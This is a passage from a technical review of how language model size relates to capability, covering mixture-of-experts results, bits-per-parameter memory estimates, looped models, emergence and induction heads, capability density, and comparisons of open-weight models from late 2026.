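Jelassi and colleagues found the same split with two artificial tasks, where the training text can't contain the answers by accident. When models had to memorise a large phone book, adding experts worked as well as enlarging a dense model. When they had to find the shortest path through a random network of points, adding experts didn't improve accuracy, but widening a dense model did. The researchers also proved that for one such path problem, a single-layer model below a certain width fails no matter how many experts it has. Real models have dozens of layers, so the proof only illustrates a possible reason for the results.

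Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of reasoning in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, all on the same 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, training loss (the error in predicting text) kept falling and scores on TriviaQA rose, but scores on GSM8K, the school maths test, rose at first and then fell. Among models with the same training loss, those with more active experts were better at maths. Python programming tests showed a similar pattern.

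Reinforcement learning on maths problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the scores, but models with the largest total parameter counts still did worse than those with intermediate counts. Removing training text related to GSM8K didn't change this pattern before further training, which makes simple overfitting to that test less likely, though it did change the results somewhat after reinforcement learning.

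A shortage of training text is probably a large part of the reason. Accuracy in maths peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. In larger models, the router spreads the same text over more experts, so each is trained on less of it. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the best number of experts might rise with more text. Their result shows that a model can have more parameters and a lower loss but be worse at maths, though it doesn't show that extra parameters harm reasoning in general.

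*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) allows the best model size to differ between skills. According to Nakamura and colleagues' summary, it found that knowledge questions favour more parameters and code favours more training text. *MoRE* (2026) gave models 5 to 6 times as many total parameters while keeping active computation equal. Their scores on knowledge tests stayed level or improved, and their scores on common sense and reasoning held steady.

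Benchmarks don't always divide cleanly into memory and reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of common-sense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues group it with memorisation. Their results don't conflict, because the former compare models with equal total parameters and the latter compare models with equal active parameters. But HellaSwag scores kept rising with total parameters in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, so if HellaSwag tests reasoning, one kind of reasoning did benefit from more experts. The phone book and the path problem avoid this classification problem.

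### How much a parameter can store

If total parameters matter most for storing facts, researchers should be able to measure how much information each parameter holds. The usual unit is the bit, the information in one yes-or-no choice. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely options takes 10 bits.

A counting argument shows why a model needs more parameters to memorise more items. Suppose a model has to memorise an arbitrary yes or no for each of n items. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers, and the model needs a different state for each. A network with W parameters, each stored in c bits, has at most 2^(cW) states, so W must be at least n/c. Jelassi and colleagues use this argument to show that no training method can make a small dense model memorise an unlimited list.

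In practice, models can store fewer bits of knowledge than their files contain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled collections of facts, each giving the value of one attribute of a thing, such as Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter's precision was cut to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

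Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so any success at prediction has to come from memory. They measured memorisation as the number of bits a model saves in describing the data it saw. If each token is one of 1,024 equally likely options and a model gives the right one a probability of one half, specifying that token takes 1 bit instead of 10, so the model has memorised 9 bits. Models of each size memorised more as the data grew, until they reached a limit.

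The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the second as a refinement of the first. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can retrieve and use in other tasks. Morris and colleagues count everything that helps to reproduce the training data, including fragments too incomplete to answer any question. Allen-Zhu and Li's stricter requirement unsurprisingly gives the lower number. Random strings also lack the regularities that a model can learn once from encyclopedia articles and reuse. On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity and then begin to generalise, while their memory of individual passages declines.

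Both figures are upper limits. At 2 bits per parameter, Gopher could store 560 billion bits and Chinchilla 140 billion, yet Chinchilla answered more factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Even allowing for the different collections, that is far more pessimistic than the estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of Wikipedia, and it suggests that what a model actually knows depends heavily on how it was trained.

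Limited storage could explain why LaMDA's groundedness improved more with size than its sensibleness did. A model needs several stored facts to make a supported claim about a sculptor, but almost none to reply sensibly to "How are you?" The largest LaMDA was also trained on more text, so its dialogue scores can't confirm this explanation.

### More computation with the same parameters

Experiments with experts leave one ambiguity. Using more active parameters also means doing more computation for each token, so either could be what helps reasoning. Looped models, also known as recurrent-depth models, separate the two by running text through the same block of layers several times. A model with N parameters that passes R times through a block of size N_loop does as much computation per token as an ordinary model with

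N + (R − 1) × N_loop

parameters. If a 1-billion-parameter model runs a 600-million-parameter block four times, for example, it computes like a 2.8-billion-parameter model but stores no more than before.

The gain from looping is smaller than the extra computation would suggest, at least for loss. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, replace N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective parameter count:

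N_eff = N + κ₁ × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂)).

The constant κ₁ is the most that looping can add, and κ₂ determines how many passes it takes to approach that limit. Chen and colleagues fitted this formula to models with up to 8 passes and used it to predict the loss with 16. The typical error was 0.009, compared with 0.031 for a formula with diminishing but unlimited gains and 0.257 for one that counts every pass as a full set of new parameters. Mixture-of-experts models kept benefiting for more passes, probably because the router can send a token to different experts each time, which brings new parameters into use.

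Looping improves reasoning more than it improves loss. According to *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), looped models trained with the same compute as ordinary ones consistently have a higher loss and recall fewer facts, but score nearly as well or better on reasoning tests. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they trained on more than a trillion tokens. A looped model with 1.3 billion total parameters, 0.3 billion of them active, matched the reasoning scores of an ordinary one with 2.9 billion total and 0.6 billion active. Both models were trained with the same compute, but the looped one needs more computation to produce each answer.

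Extra passes add computation without storage and mainly help models reason, whereas extra experts add storage with little computation and mainly help models recall facts. This is good evidence that reasoning depends more on computation than on parameter count. It also fits the finding that loss, the measure Kaplan and colleagues used, barely responds to a network's depth. A low loss on ordinary text mostly reflects many small predictions, few of which need a long chain of steps.

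*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) connects this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model also reuses its parameters, once for every token of reasoning it writes. It argues that a looped model can in theory simulate that process internally. If so, looping may help for the same reason that writing out steps helped large LaMDA models and helps newer models that reason at length before answering.

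Computation can't fully replace parameters. In *Parcae* (2026), the best number of passes during training rises with the amount of text, but the gains from adding passes only when the model answers soon level off. The largest looped models that *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* mentions have about 3 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show how much looping would help a model a hundred times that size. A model also has to store the methods it applies. Running the same layers again gives it more chances to use the algebra it has learned, but doesn't add rules it hasn't learned.

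## Experiments and theory on sudden learning

Sudden changes can occur inside a model even when its loss falls smoothly. Researchers have found several that still appear when measured with smooth metrics, but most occur while a single model is training, and only some depend on its parameter count.

### Scores that stay flat until loss is low enough

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, all from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested each copy on 12 benchmarks.

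On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school maths problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese. All three models followed the same curve, so parameter count added little to predicting a model's scores once its loss was known.

The team also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on those four benchmarks. One with 6 billion parameters was near chance after 250 billion tokens, while a model of the same size trained on up to 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) concludes from such results that emergent abilities are better understood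 as changes during training than as effects of scale.

Size still matters because it helps determine the loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model needs about 6.6 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 if it is trained on 100 billion tokens of text, 2.8 billion with 300 billion tokens, and 1.3 billion with 3 trillion. Below about 0.8 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough. These figures only illustrate the trade-off between size and text, because a loss of 2.2 on one collection of text isn't the same as 2.2 on another. A fixed loss threshold could therefore appear as a different size threshold in each model family, as happened with LaMDA, GPT-3 and PaLM.

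The metric doesn't explain the flat stretch on the two exams, because the average probability of the correct option stayed at chance level for just as long. Du and colleagues explain that loss on the correct answer can improve earlier because a model learning what exam answers look like may assign all four options a higher probability without favouring the right one.

Du and colleagues have weaker evidence for maths, where they used only exact match. Even on the exams, scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Part of the delay might come from learning the multiple-choice format, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the exams improved later because they are harder.

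### Training the same model many times

A random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, varying only the seed among models of the same size. For one task, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

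As size increased, the most common score jumped, but the share of models scoring above 20 percent mostly rose gradually. An invented example shows how both can be true. Successful models score 90 percent, failures score 5 percent, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent. The average score then rises steadily, from 13.5 to 30.5, 56 and 81.5 percent. A company that trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5 or 90 percent. It has a 71 percent chance of seeing a single upward jump, and a 25 percent chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one succeeded.

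The experiment also found a real minimum size. No model succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer, and the first successes appeared abruptly at those sizes. (An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier tokens.) Most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so a plot with one model per size would probably overstate the minimum. Depth can also matter more than parameter count in setting the minimum. On a counting task, one-layer models did almost perfectly on lengths they had trained on, but none could count further, however wide they were.

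Chance can also make larger models look worse. When Zhao and colleagues widened the networks on the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose. The average fell because models became less likely to succeed, even though the successful ones kept improving throughout. Some of the U-shaped trends in larger language models may have the same cause, though nobody has trained enough copies of those models to check.

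To test a real language model, the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the text, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into a group near zero and a group at 25 percent or above, while all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around chance or better. Raising the MMLU share above 20 percent had the same effect on the smaller models, so either more parameters or more relevant text could make success reliable. However, guessing would score 25 percent, so the split mostly separates models that learned to give a valid answer from those that didn't.

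In a grammar experiment, models had to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. Applied to "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the simpler rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On sentences that distinguish the two rules, three-layer models scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero. The larger models applied the rule they had learned more consistently, even when it was the wrong one.

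These experiments are directly relevant to the question of size, but the networks trained from scratch were tiny, and training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive.

### Induction heads

The best-understood sudden change occurs early in training. An induction head helps a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. Suppose "Dursleys" is split into the tokens "Durs" and "leys" and appears twice in a story. The mechanism works in two steps:

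1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so the first "leys" carries the information that it followed "Durs".
2. When "Durs" appears again, a head in a later layer finds the token that followed "Durs" last time and makes "leys" more likely.

The second head depends on the first, so an ordinary network needs at least two layers to do this.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which shows how well a model uses what it has read. The difference was less than 0.15 at first and rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, just as induction heads formed. A 0.4 reduction in loss means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability. A harsh metric can't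 be the cause of the rise, because the measure comes directly from loss and the change was large enough to make a visible bump in the overall training curve.

The new mechanism also caused mistakes. It made models worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", because they predicted "Dursley" again.

Two experiments support a causal link. When Olsson and colleagues altered the network so that each head could directly use the previous token, even one-layer models developed the ability, and deeper models developed it earlier. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all the benefit of earlier text. For large models they had only correlations, based on about 15 saved copies of each.

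Parameter count had little effect. Every model with at least two layers changed in roughly the same window and ended with a difference of about 0.4. For a model like GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, the window would fall within the first 2 percent of training. A comparison of finished models would not reveal the change, because all of them would already have gone through it. Large and small models may still differ in how well they learn from examples in a prompt, because the measure averages over ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues also note that the same reduction is probably harder to achieve when loss is already low.

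Smaller experiments show an even sharper change. The model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) stayed at about 50 percent accuracy on a labelling task, then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that in a simplified network the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. The timing of a sudden change can therefore be predictable.

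*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* provides weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around steps 230 to 250 of a 600-step run, the average length of the model's correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of misspelled words peaked and collapsed, while loss fell smoothly.

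Hong and Hong take the agreement between several measures as evidence of an internal reorganisation, but all the measures come from the same generated text. By default, the model output the most probable character at each step, so a tiny change in probability could have changed many words at once. They also tested only one model size, so the experiment can't show whether size matters.

### Many small skills behind a smooth curve

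*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why overall loss can fall smoothly even if models learn some things suddenly. In this account, a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills, such as ending a common phrase, help predict many tokens, while others help with very few. If models learn the most useful skills first, overall loss is an average over many small jumps.

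In their model, the share of tokens that need the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a constant. Suppose α is 1, each skill takes up 1 million parameters, and learning a skill lowers the loss on the tokens that need it from 3 to 1. Then 61 percent of tokens need the most common skill, 2.4 percent need the fifth most common, and 0.4 percent need the twelfth.

| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Loss on tokens needing skill 5 | Loss on tokens needing skill 12 |
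|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 1.78 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 million | 2 | 1.48 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 million | 4 | 1.27 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 million | 8 | 1.14 | 1 | 3 |
| 16 million | 16 | 1.07 | 1 | 1 |

The average approaches its minimum of 1 smoothly, and each doubling of size removes nearly half of the remaining gap. The last two columns drop all at once. In general, the gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), the power law that researchers observe.

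Training data can limit a model in the same way. If a model needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it, a training set of 100,000 examples contains enough for only the seven most common skills, even if the model has room for 16. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that repeating the same text wouldn't help, because it adds no new examples of rare skills. The model size at which a skill appears therefore depends on the data as well as on the number of parameters the skill takes up.

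Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Small networks of different widths learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss followed a smooth power law.

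Real language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, loss fell abruptly at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but the researchers admit that it may be simpler to assume that learning is gradual. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the abrupt drops could be due to chance.

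The theory also predicts that if loss falls with parameter count with exponent α, it should fall with training data with exponent α/(α+1). The corrected Chinchilla fit has an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds a similar mismatch for training steps and offers a "domino" model in which the two exponents are equal. This model agrees better with published results, but the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling either.

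*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites an experiment in which separating a language model's loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that the overall average had hidden. This is evidence that some learning is sudden, but not that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

### Skills that need several parts at once

The simplest version of the theory treats skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this assumption because many skills build on others. A task may require several skills, and performance may not improve until the model has learned the last one.

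The odd-or-even problem is the clearest example of this. A network that correctly uses only two of the three digits does no better than guessing, in either accuracy (50 percent) or loss, because the third digit can change whether the total is odd. Once it also uses the third digit correctly, its accuracy rises to 100 percent.

This differs from a jump under exact match, where partial credit would show steady progress. Here no score calculated from the answers can show that the network is two-thirds of the way there, so researchers would have to examine its internals. Induction heads are similar, since neither of the two heads can complete the pattern alone.

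Most tasks are less extreme, but combining skills still makes improvement steeper. The arithmetic is the same as for exact match, except that it applies to parts of the method instead of tokens in the answer. In the table's example, a model with 8 million parameters would fail a task that needs skills 3, 5 and 12, and a model with 16 million would succeed, because models learn the rarest skill last.

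A forecaster who could test a task's parts separately might be able to predict such a jump. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. But it is hard to know in advance which parts a task needs. If a model lacks only one part, training it on more examples of that part could be enough, without making the model larger.

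### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a real jump in a score isn't emergence in the scientific sense. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a simpler, higher-level description can predict a system's behaviour without tracking its parts, whether or not anything happens suddenly. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how a liquid flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following individual molecules.

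A sudden jump in performance isn't enough to show emergence. A computer program may fail until a programmer adds the final control loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also reject the comparison between scaling a language model and heating water until it boils. Temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model stands for a vast number of interdependent parameters, a huge body of human writing, or both.

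Training also makes it harder to tell whether an ability is emergent. The electrical properties of a quartz crystal arise from simple interactions between similar parts, without anyone arranging the atoms one by one. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a language model to fit text that already contains a great deal of knowledge, so an ability may simply be something the model learned. Krakauer and colleagues accept that learning systems can have emergent properties, but they want evidence from inside the network. They look for compressed representations that the model uses, a small set of reusable building blocks, or an internal reorganisation that permits a simpler description and helps with new tasks.

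By that standard, induction heads have a better claim to emergence than the MMLU threshold. The short description "find the last occurrence and copy what followed" predicts part of a model's behaviour without listing its parameters, whereas the MMLU result is only a score. Othello-GPT, a network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello, is a less certain case. It formed an internal representation of the board, but Krakauer and colleagues cite later work suggesting that this representation may be a large collection of rules of thumb.

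The philosopher Vladimír Havlík takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He argues that an ability is emergent when it belongs to the whole network and nobody can derive it from the behaviour of individual neurons. The two sides disagree over whether emergence also requires a simpler description at the higher level. Even a network that gradually learned to recognise cats would meet Havlík's definition, so it doesn't help to identify thresholds.

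Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard for emergent intelligence. A model would have to solve a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas and adapt those ideas by analogy, as physicists do when they use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A longer list of abilities wouldn't be enough, since a calculator has many efficient procedures but can't turn one into another.

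Their other example is about how quickly understanding can change behaviour. Monkeys and people can both learn associations between symbols by trial and error, and develop similar patterns of brain activity. People can reach the same pattern within minutes if someone explains the task in words. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this in a language model. In-context learning is an obvious place to look, but to meet their standard, researchers would need to show that an instruction in the prompt produces a compact internal representation that the model can reuse on other problems.

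## Comparisons of released models by size

The controlled experiments mostly used small networks, but people choose between finished models, which differ in age, data and training method as well as size. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of parameter count, but it can show how well that count predicts the capability a user will get.

### A general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score per person that accounts for as much of the shared variation as possible. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for the same pattern in AI. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and kept 591.

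The journal version of the study (2024) used 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Scores on statistics, algebra and econometrics questions tracked the general factor most closely.

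The general factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count, so a straight-line fit explains 29 percent (0.54 squared) of the variance between models. A curve explains about 6 percentage points more. Scores rose sharply between 100 million and 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Some of this flattening comes from plotting scores against the raw parameter count instead of its logarithm.

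The sample makes the correlation of 0.54 hard to interpret. The median model had 7.24 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, so many of the 591 models are probably fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Such versions have the same size but different scores, which lowers the correlation. Ilić and Gignac also lacked training-token counts for most models, so they couldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training data.

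Later studies also find a strong common factor, but its strength depends on the tests and models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also finds almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that wasn't among the five. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, needed three factors to describe 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between those tasks was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

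A common factor in test scores can come from something other than intelligence. If children aged 4 to 14 took tests of vocabulary, running and drawing, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. A statistician who didn't know their ages would find a general factor, but nobody would call it a single ability. Training compute could have the same effect on language models' scores as age has on the children's, since more training improves most scores at once.

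Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning skill at material covered in training. A test of intelligence needs new problems, and it is hard to know what is new to a model trained on much of the web. Ilić and Gignac's tests also omit short-term memory, processing speed and visual reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) covers ten areas of human ability and finds a "jagged" profile, with strong knowledge but severe weaknesses in storing long-term memories. A high score on a general factor drawn from text exams would not reveal such a gap.

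### How fast the necessary size has fallen

A model's release date also matters a great deal. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare models of different ages using capability density:

density = effective size / actual size.

The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. If a 4-billion-parameter model does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3.

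The researchers estimated effective size in three steps:

1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a formula for how loss on the test answers falls with parameters and training tokens.
2. These models were too small to score much above chance, so the researchers used larger open models to fit an S-shaped curve linking loss to score.
3. They worked backwards from each tested model's score to a loss, and from that loss to a parameter count, assuming that the reference model had trained on 1 trillion tokens.

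Among 29 base models, the highest density rose from under 0.1 for Meta's first Llama, in February 2023, to about 3 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese MiniCPM-3-4B, which works out to a doubling every 3.3 months. The version published in 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year. The law describes the best models at each date, and many new models have much lower density.

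More training text explains part of the rise. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion, so the extra text alone would give it a density of 2.9. But the same calculation gives the first Llama a density slightly above 1, while its measured density was below 0.1. Most of the rise must therefore have come from something else, such as better text or text that more closely resembles the tests.

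The second possibility is the most serious objection to the law. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, to avoid fine-tuning data that might resemble the test questions. They acknowledge that many developers now mix such data into pre-training, and that some models are over-optimised for benchmarks. On MMLU, the doubling time fell from about 144 days before ChatGPT's release to 95 days after it. They attribute this to investment and better open models, but developers may also have started training more directly for MMLU.

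The reference curve is another weak point, because it extends a trend from models with at most 800 million parameters to sizes hundreds of times larger. The researchers checked that their curve linking loss to score worked for two larger models, but this doesn't test the link between size and loss. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which helped develop MiniCPM, one of the two densest models they name. Gemma-2-9B came from a different company and did about as well, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the trend.

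Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes the law harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues found that most distilled or pruned models had a lower density than the originals. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, a distilled model that was one of the two densest. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model reasons at least as well as ordinary models ten times its size. By their figures, creating it takes less than 1/2,000 of the compute needed to train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, which can't include training the larger teacher.

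If small models improve by learning from large ones (distillation), the size a model needs to have an ability falls faster than the size needed to develop that ability for the first time. Developers don't always disclose distillation, so outsiders often can't tell how much it matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that even some models considered frontier may be partly distilled.

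### Open-weight models in late 2026

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish parameter counts. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores each model on its Intelligence Index. The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general category that includes factual recall, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table shows one model per developer from its November 2026 comparison, *开放权重模型比较*.

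| Model | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 | 16 | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 | 17 | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,000 | 42 | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 | 25 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,100 | 52 | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | 375 | 23 | 18 |
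| Beam 1.0 | 501 | 23 | 18 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 | 12 | 14 |

The largest model leads by a wide margin, but size predicts the rest of the order less well. DeepSeek's model beats Mistral's with half the total parameters and less than a third of the active ones. Qwen3.8 27B beats two models with 14 and 19 times as many total parameters. The rank correlation between score and size is 0.68 for total parameters and 0.37 for active ones. Without Kimi, the correlation for total parameters falls to 0.57. With so few models, the difference between the total and active correlations could be due to chance.

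Changing the tests can also change how large a gap looks. In August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on an older version of the index, one point behind both GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). On the November version, it is 12 points behind GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2, but the November version also uses different tests, so a near-tie on one set of tests may not hold on another.

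Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes a similar index, explains that this method can compare test-takers who sat different exams. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*.

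| Model | Total parameters, billions | Active parameters, billions | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 2,400 | 95 | 318 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 | 6 | 320 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 | 40 | 323 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 18 | 319 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 | 12 | 284 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 | 9 | 269 |

The larger model scores clearly higher in the Nemotron family and slightly higher in the GLM family. In the Qwen family, the smaller model has 1/13 of the larger one's total parameters and scores two points higher, which is best treated as a tie. A shared version number doesn't guarantee the same training, and the smaller Qwen model may have benefited from newer methods or from distillation. So even within a family, parameter count can be a poor guide to which model is better.

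The active parameter count can also mislead. A later ranking of models with 4 to 40 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, puts Qwen4 35B A3B first, ahead of Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen4 35B A3B uses 3 billion parameters per token, a ninth as many as Qwen3.8 27B.

### More computation per answer

By writing out long workings before it answers, a small reasoning model can spend more computation on a question than a large model does. The total number of operations is roughly

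2 × active parameters × tokens written.

The 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 has 95 billion active parameters, about 3.5 times as many as the 27-billion-parameter version uses. The smaller model therefore needs as much computation as the larger one when it generates about 3.5 times as many tokens. If the smaller model generates 20,000 tokens and the larger one generates 500, the smaller model performs about eleven times as many operations.

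Testing one model in different modes shows how much reasoning helps when the parameter count is fixed. Qwen3.5 122B scores 250 on the Progress Index without reasoning and 261 with it. This moves it from below to above Mistral Medium 3.5, a dense model that scores 257 and has nearly 13 times as many active parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gains 5 points when its effort setting goes from high to maximum, compared with a 4-point gap between GLM-5.3 and its Flash version, which has less than half the parameters.

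Extra effort doesn't make up for every weakness, though. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen3.8 27B took second, third and fourth place at its extra-high, medium and low effort settings. Even at the low setting, it beat all but one of its rivals, so its training must account for much of its lead.

### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

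The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, is the most extreme example of a small model beating large ones. It has about 7 million parameters, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that an earlier model of this kind, with 27 million parameters, scored 40.3 percent and beat many commercial language models.

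According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition built around these puzzles, the model starts with the puzzle, a first attempt at the answer and a set of internal notes stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times using all three, then uses the notes to revise the answer, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times. With six updates to the notes and one revision of the answer per cycle, the same small network would run 7 × 16 = 112 times over 16 cycles. Like the looped language models, it reuses its parameters to do more computation.

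The result shows that some abstract puzzles don't require a large network, though the model's score fell to 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles. The model learned only to solve puzzles, so it can't use language, follow instructions or answer questions about the world. A language model is a general system, and tasks like ARC make up a tiny part of its training, while the small model uses all of its parameters for them. Comparing their parameter counts is therefore a poor way to judge which one has the broader abilities.

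### Factual recall

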